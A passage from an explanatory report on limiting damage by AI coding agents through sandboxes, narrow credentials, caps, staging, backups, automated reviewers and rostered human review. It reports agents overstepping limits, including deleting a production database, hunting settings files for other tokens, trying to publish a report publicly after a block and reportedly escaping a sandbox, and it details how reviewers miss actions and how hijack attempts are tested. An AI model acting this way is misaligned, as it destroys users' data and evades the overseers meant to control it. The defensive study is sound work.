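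Crane and the hosting company, Railway, disagree about some details, such as whether customers could have created narrower tokens, but they agree about the most important weaknesses. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the token had the widest access available and that Railway deleted volumes immediately when the request came through its API, the channel that programs use. Customers who deleted a volume on the website had 48 hours to change their minds. Another customer appears to have lost a volume through the same gap on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did, according to the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026).

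Crane had to restore a three-month-old backup. The next day, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, three days after the deletion, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

### Isolated workspaces

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes a sandbox, or isolated workspace, for Macs. The sandbox starts a small virtual computer with its own operating system and connects it only to the project folder. The agent can run any command inside, but can't reach the rest of the disk. The login for the AI service stays outside, where a separate program adds it to the agent's requests. The user can also block all internet traffic except to the AI service.

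A workspace like this would stop an agent from wiping the user's home directory. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 42% of the reports of actual or demonstrated harm involved files or secrets outside the project. But the agent can still destroy everything in the folder it shares with the user, unless the deployer gives it a copy of the folder instead. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), Codex offers narrower protection by making the project's version history read-only even when the agent can change the other files.

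Some products offer to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox. When *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* tested Codex on commands with hidden destructive effects, the sandbox blocked them and Codex prompted the user to approve running them without it. A user who approves everything would lose the protection just when she needed it. Deployers should turn off this option where they can and let the command fail. A very capable agent may also escape the sandbox without the user's approval. Prasakis mentions an OpenAI system that escaped its sandbox through a chain of vulnerabilities and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

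The main drawback of sandboxes is the work of setting them up. In Prasakis's informal survey of 68 people who use coding agents, 26 currently used a sandbox and 35 never had. Of those 35, 60% had never considered it and about a quarter thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. Current and former users most often complained about network connections and having to set up their tools again.

### Credentials for one task

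A credential is a password, key or token that gives a program access to a service. To limit an agent's credentials, the deployer lists the operations the task needs, creates a token that covers only those, and sets it to expire when the job ends. The deployer also has to remove other tokens from anywhere the agent can search. Anthropic describes an agent that got a login error and searched settings files for other tokens, much as the PocketOS agent did.

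Agents can also use more access than they need, even when nothing has gone wrong. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites tests of 11 agents across 544 scenarios. Six of the agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured how much such limits reduce an agent's access. The tasks came from an invented company with six departments and 15 permissions, each permission weighted from 1 to 3 by risk. Restricting an agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the weighted total. Adding a small language model that predicted which permissions each task needed raised this to 84.4%.

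However, the model withheld a necessary permission in about 21% of tasks, and the 84.4% figure includes these mistakes as risk removed. If the program asks the user for a missing permission, a user who approves everything will grant it. These requests should therefore wait until morning, like other changes that loosen a rule.

Narrow credentials don't prevent an agent from misusing access it needs. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) notes that ordinary access tokens authorize a type of operation, such as making a payment, not the particular payment the user wanted. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends also limiting details such as the recipient and amount, and how much data a tool returns to the agent.

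These limits take time to set up for each new kind of task. Abdelwahab says that Railway offered tokens with narrower access, but that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

### Caps on spending and speed

A spending cap is most reliable when the bank or payment service enforces it. The designer could open a second account, keep $1,000 in it and give the agent access only to that account. The agent then can't spend more than the account holds, however many requests she approves.

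For a cap that renews itself, the worst loss is:

cap per period × number of periods before someone steps in

A limit of $500 a day allows a loss of $7,000 over a two-week holiday, so the designer also needs an overall limit. It should stay in force until she deliberately raises it, and she shouldn't be able to raise it from a prompt.

Caps can also limit how fast an agent acts. If Yue's agent could have deleted only 20 emails an hour, she would probably have lost about 20 before she reached her computer. But a rate limit doesn't help when one action does all the damage. Crane complains that Railway had neither a rate limit nor a waiting period for destructive requests. Only the waiting period would have saved his database, because the agent deleted it with one request.

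Caps are quick to set up where a service offers them, though the user will have to make unusually large payments by hand. Caps don't protect against harm that depends on content, since a single email can disclose an entire customer list.

### Staged changes and undo

Staging holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until someone accepts them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* proposes a file system for Linux, called YoloFS, that does this for every file the agent can reach:

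1. The agent works as if its changes were real, while the original files stay as they were.
2. After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and shows the agent which files it created, changed or deleted. The agent can go back to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong.
3. Nobody can undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens files in sensitive places. If the user doesn't answer in time, it refuses.
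4. At the end, the user reviews all the changes together and accepts or discards them. The agent can't accept its own changes.

The researchers tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in 8 tasks. In the other 3, it mistook the damage for part of the job. For example, it accepted a deployment script that deleted the source folder.

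With YoloFS, a user who accepts the changes without reading them would let the damage through in 3 of the 11 tasks. The study counts all 11 as protected because the user could still reject the changes at the end. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user in the other, where an inattentive user would presumably have approved it. So YoloFS would help even such a user, and keeping the old files for a month after she accepts the changes could protect her in the remaining 3 tasks.

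YoloFS also made little difference to ordinary work. On 112 routine tasks, the agent succeeded 99% of the time with it and 98% without it, and needed the user 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9. The routine tasks were single file operations, and the projects in the damage tests had at most 41 lines of code, so the results may not carry over to large projects.

A Railway customer benefited from staging in May 2026. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (2026), danniel-porto reported that an agent had replaced a database volume that had no backup. Railway's automated reply said the changes had only been staged and then discarded.

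Undoing a change can also cause damage. In *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), restoring a saved copy of a file after someone else had made a later edit erased that edit every time. Merging the versions worked when the two edits were in different paragraphs. When they were on the same line, the software left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

### Backups and delayed deletion

Backups help when the other limits fail, but only if the agent can't delete them too. The deployer should store them in a separate account where none of the agent's credentials work, and practise restoring them. In the reports that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collected, 40% of the harm with a known outcome was permanent. Grigorev recovered his course platform only because Amazon had a copy he couldn't see. Railway also keeps backups at another site, even for customers who don't set up their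 own.

Restoring a backup loses the work done since it was made. With daily backups, that is up to a day's work. Backups also take up storage, and they can't retrieve information that an agent has sent to someone else.

With delayed deletion, the service hides the data at once but keeps it for a fixed time. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May that API deletions would wait 48 hours, as website deletions already did. A delay has to cover every way of deleting the data. Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describes a 30-day trash that users can also empty immediately, so an agent with permission to empty it could bypass the delay.

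Delays also make software more complicated. In *Soft Deletion Probably Isn't Worth It*, the programmer Simon Willison relays the argument that marking records as deleted makes other database queries riskier, and that moving the records to a separate table is simpler.

Delayed deletion can work even if the user reads nothing, because people often notice when something they need is missing. Delayed sending is less reliable. The designer has ten minutes to cancel an email to an existing contact, but if she never looks at the outgoing mail, the email will be sent anyway. A longer delay helps only if somebody reads the message in the meantime.

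### Harms with no undo

Few systems for long-running agents offer a way to reverse mistakes. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found such a feature in only 27 of 435 works, and ways to reverse an outside effect, such as a payment, were rarer still. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that restoring a local file doesn't retract a version that has already been released.

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes by what it would take to recover from them. They suggest asking the user about some of these actions, but asking doesn't help if the user always approves, so the last column of the table gives a limit that would work even then.

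| Class | What recovery takes | Their suggested rule | With a user who always approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Act | Act |
| Restorable | Writing back a saved copy, if nobody outside has seen the change | Act, then notify | Act, once the copy exists |
| Compensable | A further step at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Use a fixed budget |
| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | Delay, or ask someone else |
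| Irreversible | No known remedy | Never act autonomously | Block, or hold until someone else has read it |

Researchers gave draft labels to 536 agent tools, marking 333 as having no effect and 115 as irreversible. When one of the researchers rated 148 of the tools with an AI's help, he agreed with 75 of the labels and thought 67 other tools were harder to reverse than labeled.

Disclosure is irreversible because nobody can make a recipient forget what they have read. Messages to other people are similar, since an apology may limit the harm but does not undo the message. A payment may be compensable if a known supplier will refund it, but money sent to a fraudster may be impossible to recover.

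An automated reviewer can block some of these actions but will miss others, so it is safer to remove the agent's ability to take them. Krebs on Security reports Willison's warning that attackers can steal data through an agent that has private information, reads material from strangers and can communicate with the outside world. Taking away any one of these prevents that kind of theft. The designer's agent needs her mail, which includes messages from strangers, so she should restrict what it can send. For new addresses, she could change "ask" to "never" and let the agent save a draft for her to send herself. An attacker could still try to make the agent send information to an existing contact, so she may want the same rule for attachments.

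### Testing with a user who always approves

A deployer can test these limits by replacing the user with a script and finding the largest loss that results. The script approves every request, chooses "don't ask again" whenever possible, accepts all staged changes and never cancels anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* used a similar script to count how often agents needed the user.

The test should run on a copy of the system, with fake money and recipients. The team first runs normal tasks and records how many the agent completes. It then adds faults such as these:

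| Fault | Limits under test |
|---|---|
| A clean-up script also deletes the source folder | Staging and backups |
| A settings file contains a token for the live system | Isolation and credentials |
| The agent pays the same invoice repeatedly | Spending and rate caps |
| The instruction to ask first disappears halfway through | Every limit set outside the conversation |
| An incoming email asks for the client list | Blocked sending |

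The agent may behave well during the test, so the team should also carry out the harmful actions directly, using the agent's own credentials. For each fault, the team records the loss and how long a person takes to restore the system. The owner should decide beforehand what loss and recovery time are acceptable. The test covers only the faults the team has thought of, so the team should add new incidents to the list.

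Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a month and, on average, one of them is harmful and costs up to $50,000. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, reduces the average monthly loss to at most $43,200. Capping each loss at $500 reduces it to at most $500, whatever the user does. A reviewer would have to catch 99% of harmful actions to achieve the same without a cap.

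### The objection that strict limits make agents useless

Limits do get in the way of ordinary work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reports that some sandboxes blocked test suites and project builds, and that repeated requests to leave the sandbox led people to turn it off. Noyan decided in advance that credential limits would be practical only if fewer than 10% of tasks lacked a permission they needed, and the model missed that target.

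Whether a limit is worthwhile depends on how much damage the agent could do. Suppose an agent does 200 tasks a month, the limits block 21% of them, and each blocked task takes $25 of someone's time to finish by hand. The limits then cost $1,050 a month. That is worth paying if they reduce a monthly loss from $50,000 to $500, but not if the agent only sorts newsletters and could do at most $300 of damage.

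Strict limits around a workspace can also give the agent more freedom inside it. YoloFS needed fewer approvals than Claude Code alone because the agent could change project files without asking, and the user could discard the changes later.

Users have little reason to turn off safeguards that rarely affect their work, such as backups in another account, a 48-hour wait before permanent deletion, or a spending cap well above their usual bills. A deployer should set these up first, then add narrower credentials and isolation where the possible loss justifies the inconvenience. One user of Cursor disabled its deletion protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project, but a backup it could not access would have survived.

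## Having a second model review the agent's actions

Caps and backups can't undo sending an email or leaking a password, so such actions need review before they run. An automated reviewer can do this when the user is too tired.

Anthropic launched auto mode, its reviewer for Claude Code, in March 2026 as a research preview for Team customers (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). It became the default on several plans in August and has since become the default on all plans. OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April, but Codex still sends approval requests to the user unless she selects Auto-review.

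### What the reviewer checks

Neither reviewer checks everything. In auto mode, the user's rules apply first, so a narrow allow rule lets a command through without review. Claude Code ignores very broad allow rules while auto mode is on, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review. The agent can read files and edit most files inside the project without review. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, including most shell commands and web requests.

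In Codex, the reviewer sees only requests to go beyond the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues describe a snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 ran inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720.

The two reviewers receive different information. Claude Code's reviewer sees the user's messages, the agent's actions and the project's standing instructions, which users keep in a file called CLAUDE.md. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because a persuasive one could lead the reviewer to a bad decision. It also withholds the results of the agent's actions because a web page or file might contain hostile instructions. So when the agent asks to cancel "job abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it. Codex's reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and results, and can look things up, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

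Anthropic's reviewer first gives a quick yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, it then reasons about it before making a final decision. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the first step alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two steps together blocked 0.4%. But the second step also allowed some dangerous actions that the first had blocked. In 52 real cases Anthropic collected of agents overstepping, the share missed rose from 6.6% after the first step to 17% after both. With so few cases, the true miss rate after both steps could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

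Auto mode blocks many actions by default, including sending secrets to outside services, deleting cloud storage in bulk, and running "terraform destroy", the command that removed Grigorev's database. Anthropic describes a session in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

### What happens after a block

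| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| First response | The agent receives a reason and can try another way | The agent receives a reason and must find a safer way or ask the user |
| How the user can overrule it | Approve the action from a list of recent blocks, or describe the approved action in a message | Approve that exact action for one retry, which the reviewer checks again |
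| Limit on repeated blocks | 3 in a row or 20 in total | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
| What happens at the limit | Permission prompts return until the user approves an action | Codex ends the agent's current turn |

The agent can usually handle a blocked action without involving the user. In OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewer refused seven actions. The agent found a safer way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

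Two of Claude Code's current rules are sensible for a user who is asleep and can't answer a prompt. When an unattended run reaches the limit, Claude Code now refuses the action and lets the agent keep working, whereas Anthropic's March design ended the run. If the reviewer fails to give an answer, the action doesn't run.

A user who is notified of a block shouldn't dismiss it by habit, even though it is probably a false alarm. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful, and the reviewer blocks 89% of those and 0.4% of the rest. It will block about 9 harmful actions and 40 harmless ones. A blocked action is then about 180 times as likely to be harmful as an average one, but a user who overrules every block will still be right about four times out of five, so she could easily learn to approve blocked actions by habit too.

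### How much a person adds

Anthropic ran auto mode on the same 1,053 dangerous commands that it had slipped into its paid testers' sessions. Its published counts imply this breakdown:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Auto mode alone caught 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89.0%. If every command had needed approval from both auto mode and the tester, they would have caught 943, or 89.6%, a gain of 0.6 percentage points. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, the tester would have to answer about 175,000 prompts to stop one dangerous command that auto mode would have missed.

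Part of the reason is that the testers and the reviewer tended to miss the same commands, probably because those commands looked less dangerous to both. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that got past auto mode, but they refused only 6.

For other kinds of review, we can calculate the combined catch rate as:

*r* + (1 − *r*) × *p*

Here *r* is the reviewer's catch rate and *p* is the share of the reviewer's misses that the person catches. In Anthropic's study, *p* was 6 out of 116, or about 5%. If an expert caught half of the reviewer's misses, the combined catch rate would be 94.5%, and half as many dangerous commands would get through as with the reviewer alone.

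The finding that people contribute little therefore applies only to people answering routine prompts in a test environment. A developer working on her own live system may know that a server labelled "test" holds customer data, which nothing in the conversation would reveal to the reviewer. Her advantage is even larger when she reviews plans, because every step can be safe and authorized while the plan as a whole does the wrong job. She can compare the plan with what she wanted, including anything she left out of her written instructions to the agent. Nobody appears to have measured *p* for plans or expert review. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

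Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands from the same sessions auto mode would have blocked. The 0.4% figure comes from its own staff's work, which may suit the reviewer unusually well.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

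These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what gets flagged. Suppose people ran 10,000 manual sessions and 10,000 auto mode sessions, and 24 in each group did serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 380 of the manual sessions and 1,000 of the auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though auto mode had not reduced serious harm. This could happen if, for example, an attempt that auto mode blocked also caused a flag, which would add harmless sessions to the flagged auto mode group.

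The users also differed. Auto mode was still optional, and Anthropic had advised people to keep reviewing high-stakes infrastructure by hand. If they followed that advice, the manual sessions included more work on production systems, where serious harm is easier to cause. The gap also appeared at lower levels of severity, which counts somewhat against this explanation. People may also have used auto mode for longer jobs, where more can go wrong, and that would bias the comparison the other way.

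The grader was also a model. If it resembled the reviewer, it may have missed the same harmful actions the reviewer did, which would make auto mode look safer than it was.

Anthropic could get a better estimate from the rollout of auto mode, which became the default on some plans weeks before others. It could take a random sample of all sessions on each plan, including those of people who kept manual approval, and compare how the rate of serious harm changed.

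OpenAI's evidence from real use is more limited. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. This happened most often when users had enabled full access and had neither a sandbox nor Auto-review. We don't know how many people worked that way, so we can't say how much Auto-review alone would have helped.

### Tests by outsiders

Nearly all of these figures come from companies that sell the products, but Anthropic paid two outside firms to attack auto mode. After Anthropic fixed weaknesses that Apollo Research had found, the share of Apollo's attacks that auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. The models' own resistance explains most of this result, since attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even in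 bypass mode. The reviewer made more difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19% of the time under full access and 6% with Auto-review. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

Independent researchers have reported much worse results on ordinary work with vague instructions. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 software maintenance tasks in which the user's goal is clear but the request doesn't specify how much the agent may change. Auto mode failed to stop 81% of the actions that went too far. More than a third of changes never reached the reviewer, because the agent made them by editing project files. Of the changes it did check, the reviewer missed 70% of the excessive ones and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones.

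In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in November with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, an agent from Alibaba's Qwen team. Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of the excessive actions, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. Codex's reviewer blocked 7% of the excessive actions and 10% of the others, so it didn't help to tell them apart. Each reviewer judged only its own agent's actions, and Claude Code's reviewer saw only 24 excessive ones, so these results can't be used to rank the products.

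The test is also harsh. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files from certain experiments, and the answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, though the request never mentions this limit. Of the 143 excessive actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had read. A careful person who didn't know the user might also have approved many of these actions.

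Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent could change, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again:

| Reviewer | Excessive actions approved: original request | With the limits stated | Acceptable actions blocked: original request | With the limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
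| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

(Claude Code's 67% differs from the earlier 54% because its reviewer didn't always give the same verdict on the same action.)

Stating the limits helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When the agents did all the tasks again this way, none proposed an excessive action in 384 runs. Claude Code finished 94% of the tasks correctly, up from 25%.

This helps explain why auto mode did so well on Anthropic's planted commands and so badly here. The planted commands were clearly dangerous in themselves, whereas a command that deletes a colleague's files looks just like one that deletes the user's own. Similarly, in most of the misses Anthropic examined among its 52 real cases, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorize overwriting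 the project's shared history.

A user can therefore improve the review by stating the agent's limits in the project's CLAUDE.md file. She only needs to do this once, when she is alert. Her list will probably be less complete than the researchers', which came from the answer key. A permission rule enforces a limit more strictly, where one can express it.

### Mistakes that two models share

A reviewer model that is similar to the agent may make the same mistakes, such as thinking that "old files" includes a colleague's. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Qwen Code used the same model as agent and reviewer. Anthropic's study couldn't detect this problem because its vendor had inserted the dangerous commands, whereas an agent's own mistakes have already seemed reasonable to a model.

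Two reviewers that each miss 11% of dangerous actions would together miss only about 1% if their errors were unrelated, but still 11% if they missed the same actions. Using a stronger model from the same company does not reliably reduce misses. In Codex, it raised the number of misses from 77 to 82 out of 84. In Claude Code, it cut misses from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. The number of harmless actions blocked also rose, from 23 to 134 out of 224.

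A model from another company might make different mistakes, but it can't supply a limit that the user left out. Yang and colleagues tested nine models from several companies using the same procedure. With the original requests, every model missed at least 29% of the excessive actions.

### When the user asks for the wrong thing

Both products give weight to what the user requested. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that Auto-review can approve even high-risk actions if the user has sufficiently authorized them. This makes the reviewer less annoying, but it then offers little protection against the user's own carelessness. *Ajar* (2026) reports that auto mode allowed every action tested when the user's message contained the instruction.

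The user may also not know everything that a command she requests will do. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which auto mode allowed exactly the command that the user had requested. One was a deployment tool that also overwrote source code, and the other was a database update that also dropped three tables. The study's own reviewer blocked both commands after running them in a sandbox and examining their effects. The agent then found a safe way to do each job.

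Auto mode would probably have stopped Grigorev's agent at first, but the agent could then have asked him for approval, and he might have given it. To approve the action in the conversation, he would have had to name what made it dangerous, which might have made him look at what he was about to destroy. But he could also have approved the command from the list of recent blocks without naming anything.

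Anthropic makes some exceptions. While auto mode is on, the reviewer should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside service, whatever the user writes. To send them, she has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

### Users who stop looking

People have less reason to watch an agent when an automated reviewer checks its actions. According to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. One engineer runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to. He started an agent at 10 p.m., and it worked until 5 a.m. and left him three sets of changes to review. A manager at another company is pleased that employees no longer have to monitor their agents for hours.

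An Anthropic customer story presents these as successes, and overnight work is a real benefit. But the engineer can't interrupt an agent while he sleeps, and he begins the day with seven hours of its work to check. The driving and air traffic experiments suggest that tired people are bad at noticing silent failures.

People may also give agents more dangerous work. Anthropic's testers let through 86.4% of dangerous commands and auto mode let through 11.0%, so agents would have to attempt about eight times as many under auto mode for the same number to run. That seems unlikely so far, since Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its business customers submit only about 25% more code changes. Nobody appears to have published data on whether people review finished work less carefully once they have an automated reviewer.

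### What to keep for human review

Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he thinks missing 11% of dangerous commands is still a problem. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on hijacking, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could stop some attacks hidden in outside software. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

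OpenAI describes Auto-review as a complement to a good sandbox, not a security guarantee. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who turns off Anthropic's auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on live systems, and a manager at Garner Health who doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people.

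In Claude Code, however, manual review usually replaces the automated review instead of adding to it. Manual mode doesn't use the reviewer, and under Anthropic's published order of checks, an "ask" rule sends matching commands straight to the user. Neither arrangement provides the combined 89.6%. A user who requires a prompt for every production change and then approves them all at 11 p.m. catches none of the obviously dangerous commands, most of which the automated reviewer would have caught.

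Human review is a better choice when the danger depends on something only the person knows, such as which files belong to a colleague or whether a client has agreed to a payment. The automated reviewers did badly on this kind of question, so a person who knows the answer and stops to think could easily do better. For commands that are dangerous no matter who runs them, a person would have to catch more than 89% to beat auto mode alone.

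## Organising human review around tired reviewers

Some decisions still need a person. In most products that person is whoever started the agent, whatever state they are in when the request arrives. An organisation can instead decide in advance who reviews which actions, at what hours and for how long.

### The claim that oversight weakens the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that such planning is urgent because supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. Their argument has four steps:

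1. Reliable oversight takes attention, critical thinking, knowledge of the job and an up-to-date picture of what the agent is doing.
2. Current agents make it hard to use these abilities. They produce long records faster than anyone can read them, and they expect one person to use the agent, approve its steps and foresee the consequences.
3. Long use of automation weakens the same abilities, partly because people get less practice.
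4. People who rely more on agents therefore become less able to catch the agents' mistakes.

The second step has the best evidence. Dhanorkar's study, which Passi co-wrote, found that developers felt distant from the code they had to review and treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what the agent would do.

For the third step, Mitchell and colleagues start from Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation" (1983), that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. They add recent studies of doctors who had used AI in colonoscopies, students who relied on chatbots, and people who wrote essays with AI and showed weaker connectivity between brain regions. But these people were using AI to do a task rather than supervising an agent, and weaker connectivity doesn't show that they would miss more errors. Some of the evidence about supervising agents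 comes from blog posts and an anonymous Reddit comment. Mitchell and colleagues cite no study that followed agent supervisors over months and counted the errors they caught. They give good reasons to expect supervisors to get worse, but how much and how quickly is unknown.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies train models on people's ratings, and often judge agents by how users respond to them. A tired user may approve a plan because it reads smoothly. If the company counts her approval as a success, training rewards confident plans that are easy to skim, and users then read even less carefully.

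Some evidence supports parts of this loop. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users preferred and trusted models that flattered them, but they don't show that any company has trained an agent on tired people's approvals, or that a product got worse as a result. They propose testing for the loop by checking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user shows signs of fatigue. They also want developers to compare approvals with independent measures of oversight before training on those approvals.

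Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that people fail to adapt. Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but a tired person still has to read the explanations, and a better interface doesn't make a long shift shorter. Some people think well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such AI, and that current regulations and safety policies require oversight.

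In Anthropic's study, people added less than one percentage point to what the automated reviewer caught. Because oversight also wears people down, an organisation could reasonably have them review fewer routine commands. The same cut would not be reasonable for decisions that depend on facts only a person knows, which are the ones where protecting reviewers' attention is worth the money.

### Breaks, rotation and duty hours

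Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 ways to support reviewers. They took most of these from earlier research and did not test them on people overseeing agents. They point out that some, such as breaks, rotation and separate roles, don't depend on the reviewer's judgement at the time, so they can still work when the reviewer is tired.

**Breaks** probably help most when someone is watching for rare events, since vigilance can decline within minutes. The case for breaks is weaker when people handle varied requests. The Swedish nurses, for example, rated calls much the same before and after their breaks. A ten-minute break every hour takes up a sixth of the reviewer's time, during which the agent must wait or a colleague must step in. Breaks also won't make up for lost sleep.

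**Rotation** moves people between tasks, or between doing a job with AI and doing it alone. It should reduce habituation, and working without AI maintains the skill reviewers need. The drawback is that a reviewer who takes over from another doesn't know what the agent's user said yesterday. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, also recommends rotation. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) also suggests a maximum workload per shift and "cool-down" periods after high-stakes or distressing decisions. These are recommendations for self-assessment, and the checklist includes no trial results to support them.

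**Shifts** divide a long job between several people. Mitchell and colleagues cite as a model the US rules for airline pilots, which require at least ten hours of rest before duty and allow less time on duty when it begins at night. Pilots must also confirm that they are fit to fly. The limits apply even when a pilot hasn't noticed that she is tired, and the declaration can catch a pilot who had time to rest but slept badly.

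Mitchell and colleagues give no figures for how many errors these rules prevent, so the rules are a reason to try duty limits for reviewers, but they can't be used to predict how much the limits would help. Hours worked are also a rough guide to fatigue, as the study of intensive-care doctors showed. Unlike a pilot, a reviewer can go home and approve requests from her phone, so a duty limit works only if the software stops accepting her approvals when her shift ends.

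### A reviewer who gains nothing from approval

The person who started the agent usually wants the job finished and may have a deadline. A colleague without that deadline has less reason to approve quickly. She may also find it easier to open the insulting complaints that the original user was avoiding.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend this separation and want employers to stop rewarding reviewers for how much they approve. The reasoning is sound, but they cite no trial that measures the benefit. The main drawback is that the colleague knows less about the job. If the danger depends on whether a client agreed to a payment, she has to ask, or the user has to note beforehand whether the client agreed. She may also refuse too often if delays don't affect her.

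### When a second approver helps

If one reviewer catches 70% of errors, two working independently should together catch 91%. But people may put in less effort when they know someone else is checking, a tendency psychologists call social loafing.

Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, measured inspection effort using simulated mammograms that contained rare targets. In each of two experiments, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs, one after the other. Second inspectors showed no sign of loafing when they could not see their partner's marks. When they could see the marks, they searched for significantly less time than the first inspectors. In both experiments, the pairs still found more targets than people working alone.

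Two reviewers don't always do better than one. Cymek describes an earlier simulation of a chemical plant in which two people monitored the automation at the same time. Each checked it less than a person working alone, and the two together did not check it significantly more than that person did. In another study, people who proofread a document after a very reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors.

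A second reviewer may add little when attention is already poor. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. Two reviewers working independently at that rate would together stop about 25%. If sharing the job halved each person's rate, they would together stop only 13%, slightly fewer than one reviewer alone.

A second approver is therefore worthwhile for a few serious actions, provided she decides before seeing her colleague's answer. She also shouldn't see the automated reviewer's verdict first, since Cymek notes that people may loaf when their partner is a machine too. This arrangement doubles the reviewing time and produces disagreements, so the team needs a rule for settling them. The safest rule is to delay the action when the approvers disagree.

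### Checks on the reviewer's attention

A reviewer can record her own view before she sees the agent's. For example, she might write down whom the company should pay and how much, then open the agent's payment request. This is worth doing because the analysts who worked with an agent usually adopted its choices. Mitchell and colleagues cite an experiment in which forcing people to think before accepting an AI's suggestion reduced over-reliance, though users may dislike such systems. The method suits payments and plans, but it makes little sense for a single command, because the reviewer can't predict which one the agent will choose. A tired reviewer may also type anything just to see the agent's request.

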